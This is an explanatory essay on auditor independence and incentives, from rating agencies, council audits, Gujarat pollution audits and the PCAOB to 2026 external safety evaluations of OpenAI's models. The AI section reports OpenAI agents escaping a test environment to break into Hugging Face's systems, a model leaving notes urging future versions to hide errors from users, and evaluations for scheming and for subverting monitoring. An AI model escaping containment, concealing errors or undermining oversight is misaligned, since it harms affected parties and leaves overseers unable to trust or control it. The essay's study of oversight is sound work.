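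On 5 June 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, announced agreements with Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch (New York Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements*, 2008). According to *Agencies agree fee reform*, the agencies would receive a fee for their initial review even if the bank didn't select them. They would also disclose information about the deals they had reviewed, which could help investors notice when a bank had consulted an agency and then dropped it.

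The effect depends on the size of the upfront payment. CBS News's *N.Y. attorney general eyes credit ratings agencies* calls the payments partial. Suppose an agency gets $50,000 for the review and another $450,000 if the bank picks it. An agency that loses the job for being strict is now paid for its review, but it still loses 90% of the possible income. Shopping around costs the bank more, with three reviews now costing $150,000, but a better rating may be worth much more than that. Even if the bank paid the whole $500,000 upfront, it could still try a different agency for its next security.

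Critics made a similar point when Cuomo announced the deal. According to Rhode's *Talk is cheap*, they saw the underlying problem as the agencies getting their income from the companies whose securities they rated.

The agreement is a useful model for writing an upfront-fee rule, but it provides almost no evidence that such a rule makes ratings more accurate. It covered only securities backed by riskier, non-prime mortgages, and that market had already collapsed, so there were few new deals to test it on. According to Asset Securitization Report's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*, it ran for 42 months, so it would have ended around December 2011. The agencies had six of those months to put it into practice, and it imposed no financial penalties. Cuomo's successor, Eric Schneiderman, later began examining whether the agencies had complied, which suggests that their compliance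 was not well established.

### The case against fixing fees

Under a fixed fee, clients benefit less when auditors become more efficient. If a laboratory finds a way to test the dye works for $600 instead of $800, it keeps the saving until the regulator notices and lowers the fee scale. If fees were negotiable, a rival would eventually offer the dye works a lower price. The laboratory is also paid the same for careless work as for good work, unless somebody checks.

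England kept some price competition by holding a tender, but the market remained concentrated. In the earlier contracts, two firms had 70% of the market by value. The 2022 tender reduced the top two firms' share to 59%, but the largest firm still had 36%, above PSAA's intended maximum of 34%. With so few suppliers, a regulator can't easily replace a firm that thinks the price is too low.

Regulators also make mistakes, and a mistake in a national scale affects everyone it covers, while a council that negotiates too low a fee harms only its own audit. When PSAA's scale fell behind, auditors needed fee variations at most councils in the same years. The method can also carry old errors forward. PSAA's *2023/24 audit fee scale* started from the previous year's fees and added recurring extra work, new national requirements, local changes and the new contract prices. If the previous fee had missed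 something about a council, the new fee would miss it too unless somebody noticed.

The government's main remedy was to let PSAA set fees later. PSAA must now set the scale before 1 December of the year it covers, which lets it use more recent figures. MHCLG considered letting PSAA amend the scale during the year but preferred not to, because councils need to know their costs when they budget. MHCLG also proposed standard fee variations, so that a new national requirement would lead to one decision for a group of councils instead of hundreds of separate arguments.

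Fixing the fee moves the bargaining from individual audits to the fee scale. This is an improvement because a council that wants a lower scale can't reward a particular auditor for a favourable report. But the payers have an advantage in bargaining over the scale. PSAA's consultation on the 2026/27 fees received 146 responses, 140 from the bodies that pay the fees and three from audit firms. When fees were due to rise by 9.5% for 2024/25, 47% of those who expressed a view opposed the proposal (PSAA, 2024). PSAA's *Consultation outcome* records that smaller bodies want their fees to reflect their simpler accounts, which may be justified in some cases.

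Councils don't always resist fee increases. The Local Government Association, which represents them, accepted PSAA's method for the 151% increase and asked central government to pay for it (LGA). PSAA also confirmed the 2026/27 scale exactly as proposed. Still, a regulator that hears mostly from payers will tend to learn about fees that are too high sooner than about fees that are too low. In England, it became obvious that fees were too low only when the audits stopped arriving.

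## Checking auditors' work and paying for accuracy

A laboratory assigned to the dye works by lottery, at a fixed fee of $1,000, gains nothing by pleasing the manager. But it earns the same $1,000 whether its engineer measures the dust or makes up a number. The manager can also still offer the engineer a bribe for a favorable figure. To prevent either, somebody has to check the work, and the laboratory has to lose something if the work is bad.

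### When it pays to do the work

Suppose a proper visit costs the laboratory c more than an invented report. With probability q, a second body repeats the measurement, and a laboratory that made up its figure then loses B, which could be a fine, a bonus or future work. Skipping the visit saves c for certain and costs q × B on average, so a laboratory that cares only about money does the work when

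q × B ≥ c

If skipping the dye works saves $600 and the chance of a backcheck is 20%, B has to be at least $3,000, which is three times the fee.

This assumes that a backcheck always exposes an invented figure and never catches an honest laboratory. In practice, a guess may turn out to be close, and a genuine reading may look wrong because the boiler was burning different fuel a week later. Let f be the chance that an invented figure fails the comparison and h the chance that an honest one does. Doing the work only reduces the risk of failing from f to h, so the condition becomes

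q × (f − h) × B ≥ c

With f at 70% and h at 10%, B has to rise from $3,000 to $5,000. An honest laboratory would then lose $5,000 on 2% of its visits, an average of $100 per visit. The fee has to cover that loss, or honest laboratories will leave.

In their report for 3ie, Duflo and colleagues favour moderate values of both q and B for Gujarat. They reject checking very rarely with an enormous penalty, which could save money, partly because the law limits the penalties available. They also point out that rarer checks make bribery cheaper, because there are fewer checkers to bribe, and more worthwhile, because each check matters more to the auditor.

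### Whether Gujarat's bonus was large enough

Gujarat's auditors visited each plant three times a year, and engineers backchecked 20% of the visits. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one backcheck at a plant during the year is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

or about 49%. Taking the measurements cost an auditor roughly 26,000 rupees more per plant than inventing them. For an auditor with a single plant, B would therefore have to be at least 26,000 / 0.488, or about 53,300 rupees. This is more than the whole flat fee of 45,000. The accuracy bonus put only 17,500 rupees at stake, the difference between the top rate of 52,500 and the bottom rate of 35,000. Multiplied by 0.488, that is about 8,500, a third of what was needed.

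The bonus was a stronger incentive for auditors with more plants, because their rate depended on all their backchecks and applied to every audit. An auditor with ten plants made 30 visits, so at least one backcheck was almost certain. If it invented all its measurements and was placed in the bottom group, it would lose 17,500 rupees per plant. That is 8,500 rupees less than it saved by not doing the work, so the bonus alone would not have been enough to get an auditor with average costs that was taking no measurements to start taking them. It could have been enough for one that was already doing part of the work.

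The threat of losing future work could close the gap, which comes to 85,000 rupees for ten plants. An accurate auditor on the top rate earned 52,500 rupees for a textile plant that cost about 40,000 to audit, so ten plants a year would bring a profit of 125,000. To close the gap, the chance of exclusion would have to be 68% if exclusion cost the auditor one year of that profit, but only about 14% if it cost five years, ignoring interest. A permanent scheme could therefore deter cheating with a much lower chance of exclusion.

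The auditors reported more honestly in 2009, before the bonus existed, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The higher fee also gave them more to lose. In a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires that Duflo and colleagues cite, higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

### Ranking auditors by accuracy

Gujarat set the bonus by ranking auditors against one another, which let the researchers know the total cost in advance. But under this method, a quarter of the auditors receive the lowest rate even if everyone does excellent work, and half receive the highest rate even if everyone cheats. A fixed standard of accuracy would avoid both results, but the regulator would not know the total cost in advance.

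A year's backchecks may also be too few to rank auditors reliably. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 auditors hired by plants in the old scheme. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, but only seven did so by more than chance could easily explain. The ranking could identify the worst auditors, since the lowest under-reported by about 1.5 standard deviations, but the auditors a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list were only 0.32 standard deviations apart.

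A team with the maximum of 15 plants makes 45 visits a year and can expect nine backchecks. If an honest auditor's score on a single backcheck has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of its average over nine backchecks is 1/√9, or 0.33, about as large as the gap between those two auditors. Some of the difference in their pay would be due to chance.

An auditor's measured accuracy can also depend on which plants they are assigned. In the trial, the median backcheck was ten days after the audit, so a careful auditor could look careless if a plant's emissions varied a lot from day to day. A lottery distributes such plants fairly over many assignments, but an auditor with only three plants may still get more than their share. Doing backchecks sooner would help, as would comparing each error with the normal variation at that type of plant.

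Another problem is that Gujarat's scoring formula kept the plus or minus sign of each error, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. The example below shows the effect for invented auditors, with errors in standard deviations.

| Auditor | Errors at four plants | Average with signs | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | +0.2, −0.2, +0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Protects two plants and exaggerates at two others | −1.0, +1.0, −0.5, +0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
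| Exaggerates everywhere | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.50 |

A regulator can't use the signed average to tell the careful auditor from the one protecting two plants. If the regulator preferred higher scores because auditors usually err on the low side, the auditor who exaggerates everywhere would rank first. Paying auditors for a small average error, ignoring signs, fixes both problems but penalizes them for ordinary random variation. A regulator could set pay by the size of the errors and use their signs to look for bias.

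This weakness probably did little harm in the trial, since auditors on accuracy pay still under-reported slightly on average.

Even without a bonus, accuracy may have had some commercial value for auditors in Gujarat. Under the old scheme, plants whose auditor was at the 75th percentile for accuracy received 22% fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders, than plants whose auditor was at the 25th. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for pollution that the board's own inspectors had found earlier. Duflo and colleagues think that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the board that they had little to hide. With only 17 auditors, the evidence is suggestive at best. If a lottery assigned auditors, plants could no longer choose accurate ones, so accuracy would no longer help auditors win clients. This strengthens the case for the regulator to pay for accuracy.

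### Bribes after assignment

It takes a bigger penalty to prevent bribery than to prevent laziness. Suppose a false report saves the dye works V in fines and cleaning costs. If the laboratory also skips the visit, the two sides gain c + V between them and risk q × B. They can find a bribe that suits both unless

q × B ≥ c + V

If c is $600, V is $3,000 and q is 20%, B must be $18,000, six times the amount needed to make the laboratory do its work. This calculation leaves out any punishment for the plant, which would make bribery less attractive.

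The economist Jean Tirole modelled this kind of collusion in 1986, with a supervisor (here, the auditor) who reports on an agent (the plant) to a principal (the regulator). The plant will pay the auditor to hide damaging evidence, so the regulator has to make disclosure worth more to the auditor than the bribe. Tirole assumed that the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. But an engineer can easily forge a dust reading, so a reward for each violation reported would tempt him to invent some, or to demand money from a clean plant for not doing so. Backchecks that punish exaggeration as well as under-reporting protect the plant from this. A fixed fee also stops an assigned auditor from charging whatever the plant would pay to avoid a bad report.

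Random assignment makes bribery harder but not impossible. A manager and an auditor can't enforce a bribe in court, so they have to trust each other, and they have little reason to if the auditor changes every year. Assigning the same auditor for longer weakens this protection.

A plant can also pay off its auditor through consulting fees, which don't look like a bribe. In Gujarat, 44% of the plants in the old scheme hired an environmental consultant in 2010, and they paid an average of 34,000 rupees, more than they paid for an audit. Auditors also sold this kind of advice. A regulator that assigns auditors therefore needs to bar them from consulting for the plants they audit, including for some time after the audit.

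### How the PCAOB inspects audit firms

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, checks auditors on a much larger scale. Every year it inspects firms that audit at least 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller ones at least once every three years. While Gujarat's engineers tested whether a reading was right, PCAOB inspectors review the auditor's files to see whether it gathered enough evidence for its opinion. A serious failure to do so is called a Part I.A deficiency. The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong.

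CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), an article by the former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer, describes how a firm can contest inspection findings. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to send the board its objections, and the board can change the text. After the board approves the final version, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review particular findings. The SEC can decline, but if it accepts, it is supposed to overturn only arbitrary findings.

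The PCAOB publishes its findings on individual audits, but by law its criticism of a firm's overall quality control stays private unless the firm fails to deal with it within 12 months, according to the PCAOB (2026) report on KPMG. Firms therefore have a year to fix these problems before their clients can read about them.

The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), whose clients make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, and the last from Flook (2026), *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

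| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Smaller firms do worse. BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two by size, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Across all inspected firms, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the securities broker audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

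These rates alone can't show whether inspections improve audits, because there is no comparison group of similar auditors who expected no inspection. In Gujarat, the auditors under the old scheme provided one. A firm may also learn to write better files without doing better audits. The rate more than doubled between 2020 and 2022 and then fell by more than two thirds by 2025. Changes in audit quality could explain this pattern, but so could changes in how strictly inspectors judged the files.

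### Doubts about the 2025 results

The PCAOB's 2025 inspection results, published in August 2026, raised questions about how strict its inspectors were. Since the start of the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Kramer reports that in July the law firm King & Spalding told audit firms there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

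Kramer argues that the improvement is too large to take at face value. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate for 2025 would have been between 14% and 17%. EY's rate fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* gives the counts as 18 of 64 audits and three of 64. Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's combined fall at about 1 in 14,000.

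He also finds the dates of the reports odd. In 2025, all four reports had the same date. In 2026, the reports on KPMG and Deloitte were dated 21 May, the one on PwC 12 June and the one on EY 22 July. He suspects that the board, or less likely the SEC, removed findings after firms objected. He admits that he is speculating, since the law keeps the process secret.

The evidence supports his questions more than his suspicion. His trend starts from the 2022 peak, and a fall to 8% looks less extraordinary beside the 12% recorded in 2020. The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton show that inspectors were still finding faults, although that would also be true if only the most influential firms had received favours. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the audit profession's own body, credits firms with "meaningful progress". But the PCAOB published a staff study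 with the previous year's improvement and nothing similar with this much larger one. However, it is not retreating everywhere, since its chair wants a permanent inspection programme for brokers' auditors by early 2027.

### Who checks the checkers

The SEC is supposed to check the PCAOB, but the PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for EY, the inspected firm with the steepest improvement. Kramer found no public statement on whether they had stayed out of decisions about EY, and he has no evidence that any of them intervened. Companies' audit committees can ask their auditors for the draft findings and any objections, and Congress could hold hearings. Publishing a count of the findings that the PCAOB's board or the SEC had removed would be simpler, but it would probably need a change in the law.

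In the Gujarat trial, the engineering colleges that did the backchecks also took most of the measurements in the final pollution survey. If they had favoured the new scheme, both main results would have been biased. The researchers had no particular reason to suspect this, but a permanent scheme would need some protection against biased checkers.

Another layer of inspectors would need checking too. It is cheaper to keep each checker unsure when somebody will test its work. A regulator could assign the colleges at random and occasionally send two to the same chimney without telling either. It could also use an existing procedure for court cases in Gujarat, where officials divide a water sample into parts and seal them against tampering. A second laboratory could analyse one of the sealed parts months later, and any changes at the plant in the meantime wouldn't affect the result.

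Another method is to plant an error and see whether the auditor finds it. In their 3ie report, Duflo and colleagues describe the economist David Rahman's proposal that an employer secretly add $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports a surplus. They thought it impractical to make factories pollute more just to test auditors, but a regulator could send a laboratory a bottle of water of known composition, labelled as an ordinary sample. This works because the regulator already knows the right answer. Such a test is much harder to arrange when the auditor has to judge something with no settled measure, such as the risk from an AI model.

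## How the auditors of AI developers are chosen and paid in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI voluntarily agreed to let four outside organisations assess parts of its safety work from inside the company. OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed with each of them what its staff could see, whom they could speak to and what they could publish. Two of the four, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published many of their terms. American states and the European Union have also started to make rules for such audits, and most of these rules let the developer choose its own auditor.

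### From tests before release to evaluators on site

Outside testing of AI models began as a voluntary step before release. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI let these teams use their own methods.

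OpenAI kept more control over how the results reached the public. In its answers to a survey, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its testers, along with the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. It said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with a new model. Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so a developer can't withhold payment from them. But an institute without legal powers still needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

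In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Mother Jones, they first got two days on site and later returned twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the magazine relies here on what the investigators themselves wrote.

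Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pledged in September to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. According to an opinion article in the Financial Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control by the developer. An evaluator with both rights would have far more freedom than any of the four that OpenAI signed.

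OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. They centre on the "safety case", a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Evaluators would check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff followed its conditions. Developers would get time to fix problems before evaluators published them, and could request redactions.

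In October, METR described what it would want for a study of unreleased models. It said evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. It proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and asked to analyse the company's internal incidents.

### The four agreements

OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November. The table shows what each evaluator examines. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.

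| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tests may have missed | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records |
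| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, in the company's words |

The engagements also differ in length. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months, while Transluce has six weeks for its pilot. On Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale of assurance, Transluce's pilot is closest to the lowest level and Apollo's is closer to the second.

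Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it when used inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. There is some reason to doubt the first claim. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had earlier found that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, began during training to leave notes advising future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo can examine only the models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI.

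METR has more freedom, since it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but it can study only one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a study of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models, but they have not yet settled its scope.

The agreements focus on how models behave. None of the four evaluators is assigned to test whether an intruder could steal a model's weights. Transluce will look at safety-case documents now and hopes to study how test results affect decisions to release a model in early 2027. But thezvi objects in the newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is a significant gap because OpenAI's September principles mentioned checking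 whether staff had followed the conditions of a safety case.

### What the evaluators live on

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI will pay for computing, supply devices and provide a temporary workspace. In its earlier evaluations, METR similarly declined payment from developers but accepted free model access and computing credits.

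Refusing a fee removes one way of putting pressure on an evaluator. In the dye works model, an honest report cost the laboratory (w × F) + (d × Q), where F was this year's fee and Q was the value of keeping the client. For an unpaid evaluator, F is zero, but Q isn't. It consists of the chance to study the developer's next model, which brings research results, public standing and perhaps donations. Suppose an evaluator values a second assessment at $500,000, and a harsh first report raises the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points. Then

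D = (w × 0) + (0.2 × $500,000) = $100,000

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's State Assembly who has worked on audit laws, has heard this concern from evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she quotes them as saying "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand and doesn't name the evaluators, but it matches the pressure the model predicts.

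The six-week Transluce pilot starts in early December and ends around the middle of January. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Because OpenAI has the right to see the first report before publication, it may know what Transluce found while the two are still negotiating how much Transluce will see next time. METR is in a similar position until the scope of its second study is settled.

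Transluce is partly protected because it will report publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined, which would make it somewhat harder for OpenAI to quietly punish it with worse access. Donors who value frankness may also help to keep a non-profit honest, because it would lose their money if it hid a finding and somebody exposed it. This is similar to DeAngelo's argument about an audit firm's other clients, and it has the same weakness, since donors can only react to misconduct that comes to light.

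A smaller problem is that evaluators depend on OpenAI to pay for computing. An evaluator that gets an odd result may need to run the test another thousand times. Agreeing on a computing budget at the start would reduce this problem.

Commercial evaluators have other ties to developers. Goodfire sells interpretability, the analysis of what happens inside a model. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But an evaluator's owners can have far more at stake than an audit fee, since a developer that has considered buying the company once could make another offer.

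Goodfire's assignment also looks more like a service to OpenAI than an audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for the work, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Accountants require an audit to have at least one intended user other than the party responsible for what is being audited, which here is OpenAI. The published part could therefore qualify as an audit if Goodfire reaches a conclusion about OpenAI's safety in it, but help with debugging a training run would not.

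Apollo and OpenAI have previously done joint research, testing OpenAI's methods for stopping models from scheming (covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Apollo now has to assess whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming. Its experience makes it well qualified, and stress-testing a method is different from designing it. But a close working relationship can make an auditor more lenient, as the factory audits suggested.

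### Who approves the staff and the interviews

OpenAI must approve every Transluce employee who takes part, and it can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible before giving someone access to unreleased models. But a client could also use them as a pretext to exclude an auditor's employee it finds difficult, and outsiders would struggle to tell when that had happened.

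The rules on talking to employees are tighter. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that evaluators contacted by an employee who is not on the approved list must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

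Apollo also can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can look for the gap in the records if they are within the agreed scope. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can't publish the engineer's claim, but it can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

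This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who are mistaken. It also lets the company keep an accurate but embarrassing account out of the report when the only other evidence is outside the agreed scope. The right to disclose a refusal helps readers, but they can't tell whether OpenAI refused because the account was false or because it was true.

### Who controls the report

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The second restriction matters more, because the public has no other way to learn about those models. A developer may use its most capable system internally for months before releasing a version to customers.

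Apollo will publish two reports, the first on what training encourages and the second on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how a redaction affects its conclusions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), these limits could make it hard for other researchers to check how Apollo reached its findings. If nobody else can check an audit, the chance p that a careless or dishonest evaluator is exposed stays low.

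OpenAI also had legal reasons to be cautious about disclosure. In the week of the announcement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company facing such a lawsuit may want to restrict written evidence of its failures for reasons that have little to do with intellectual property. The agreement with Apollo rules out withholding data merely because it is unfavourable, but the two sides may disagree about whether a particular redaction breaks that rule.

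Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to senior executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the first steps fail, it can also go directly to the committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This arrangement resembles a company auditor reporting to an audit committee rather than to the executives. It lets the evaluator complain to a body above the managers, but that body is still part of the audited organisation.

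The Financial Express article, written by an investor, suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. The public version would still state the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and whether there was any serious disagreement. This would keep dangerous details secret without letting the developer decide whether to withhold embarrassing findings. Someone would have to choose and pay the reviewer, and both sides would have to trust the reviewer with the secrets.

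### The argument over "employee-like" access

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but critics said the November agreements fell far short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what an outsider has failed to ask about.

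OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

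The critics have the better evidence on whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise. Transluce, which has an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI can still fairly say that it has given outsiders more access than they had before. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, whereas Apollo has four months.

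The dispute is sharper because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's report on the attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. All three now say that the new arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all, given Altman's promise.

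The three have a grievance against their former employer, which is a reason to treat what they say with some care, but they also know from the inside how such a collaboration works. Thezvi leaves open whether the dismissals were justified and thinks they could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds, because an engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over information sharing, and isn't sure what may be shared, has a strong reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

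The access limits may also affect what the evaluators can conclude. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers had warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. An inconclusive result seems most likely for the claim that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. A single attempt would disprove that claim, but evaluators could infer little about other models and periods from finding no attempts in the selected ones.

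### Standards that evaluators want

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for industry standards. They want developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want developers to give several groups the same level of access as their own safety employees. OpenAI's agreements give several groups access and some editorial control, but not the same level of access as its safety employees.

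The four evaluators provide little check on one another because they mostly examine different things. Apollo and METR both examine what happens during training, so one may notice something the other missed. But none of the others repeats Transluce's work, so they might not catch a mistake in its assessment of OpenAI's tests. To check each other as Gujarat's engineers checked the auditors, two evaluators would need to examine at least one of the same questions, using some of the same evidence.

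The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions of the OpenAI pilot. A common format would let readers compare evaluators' access, which is difficult now because each agreement uses its own terms.

Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, as Bazerman and his colleagues warned about financial auditors. The usual limits on fees wouldn't cover every important tie either. An evaluator that takes no money from OpenAI would easily pass an income test like the Fair Labor Association's, even if its most important research depended on OpenAI giving it access again. A rule for evaluators would also have to cover access, free computing, joint research and talks about a takeover.

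Some people also want to change where the money comes from. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool funds to pay evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed this idea, and the AI Assessment Fund would put it into practice. Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work.

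### American laws and the voluntary accord

American lawmakers have mostly taken up the independent verification organisation (IVO) model, in which a government licenses or approves private bodies to audit AI developers. Under the main American proposals, a developer would typically choose and pay its own IVO, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which criticises this arrangement and recommends compulsory insurance instead.

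California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private body accredited by the state attorney general. The essay reports that the bill failed in the 2026 session. Jefferson Public Radio later reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September that sets standards for IVOs. It named the law's author as Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind SB 813. Because this report is more recent, California probably now has an IVO law. The report doesn't mention protection from lawsuits, so the law may differ from SB 813 on that point.

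Newsom also signed a law, which began as AB 1405, creating a registry of evaluators. A regulator would first need a registry to assign evaluators by lottery, but a registry alone doesn't stop developers from choosing their own. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit.

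Under a pilot that Connecticut enacted in the spring of 2026, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a developer in court but not shield it completely. The state limits who can enter the market, but the developer typically picks from the approved bodies, which leaves room for auditor shopping, as when an Italian town picks from a shortlist. The legal benefit also makes a favourable result worth more to the developer than a good report alone.

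The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest frontier AI developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. The government would then use the audits as well as the client, but an auditor that needs the client to hire it again can still soften what it reports.

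President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI says that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, so it evidently considers it acceptable to choose its own evaluators.

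### European rules

The EU's AI Act offers two routes to an outside evaluation of a general-purpose model. One is through its voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025. Developers that follow the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. The developer appoints the evaluators, and can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 working days as one way to search.

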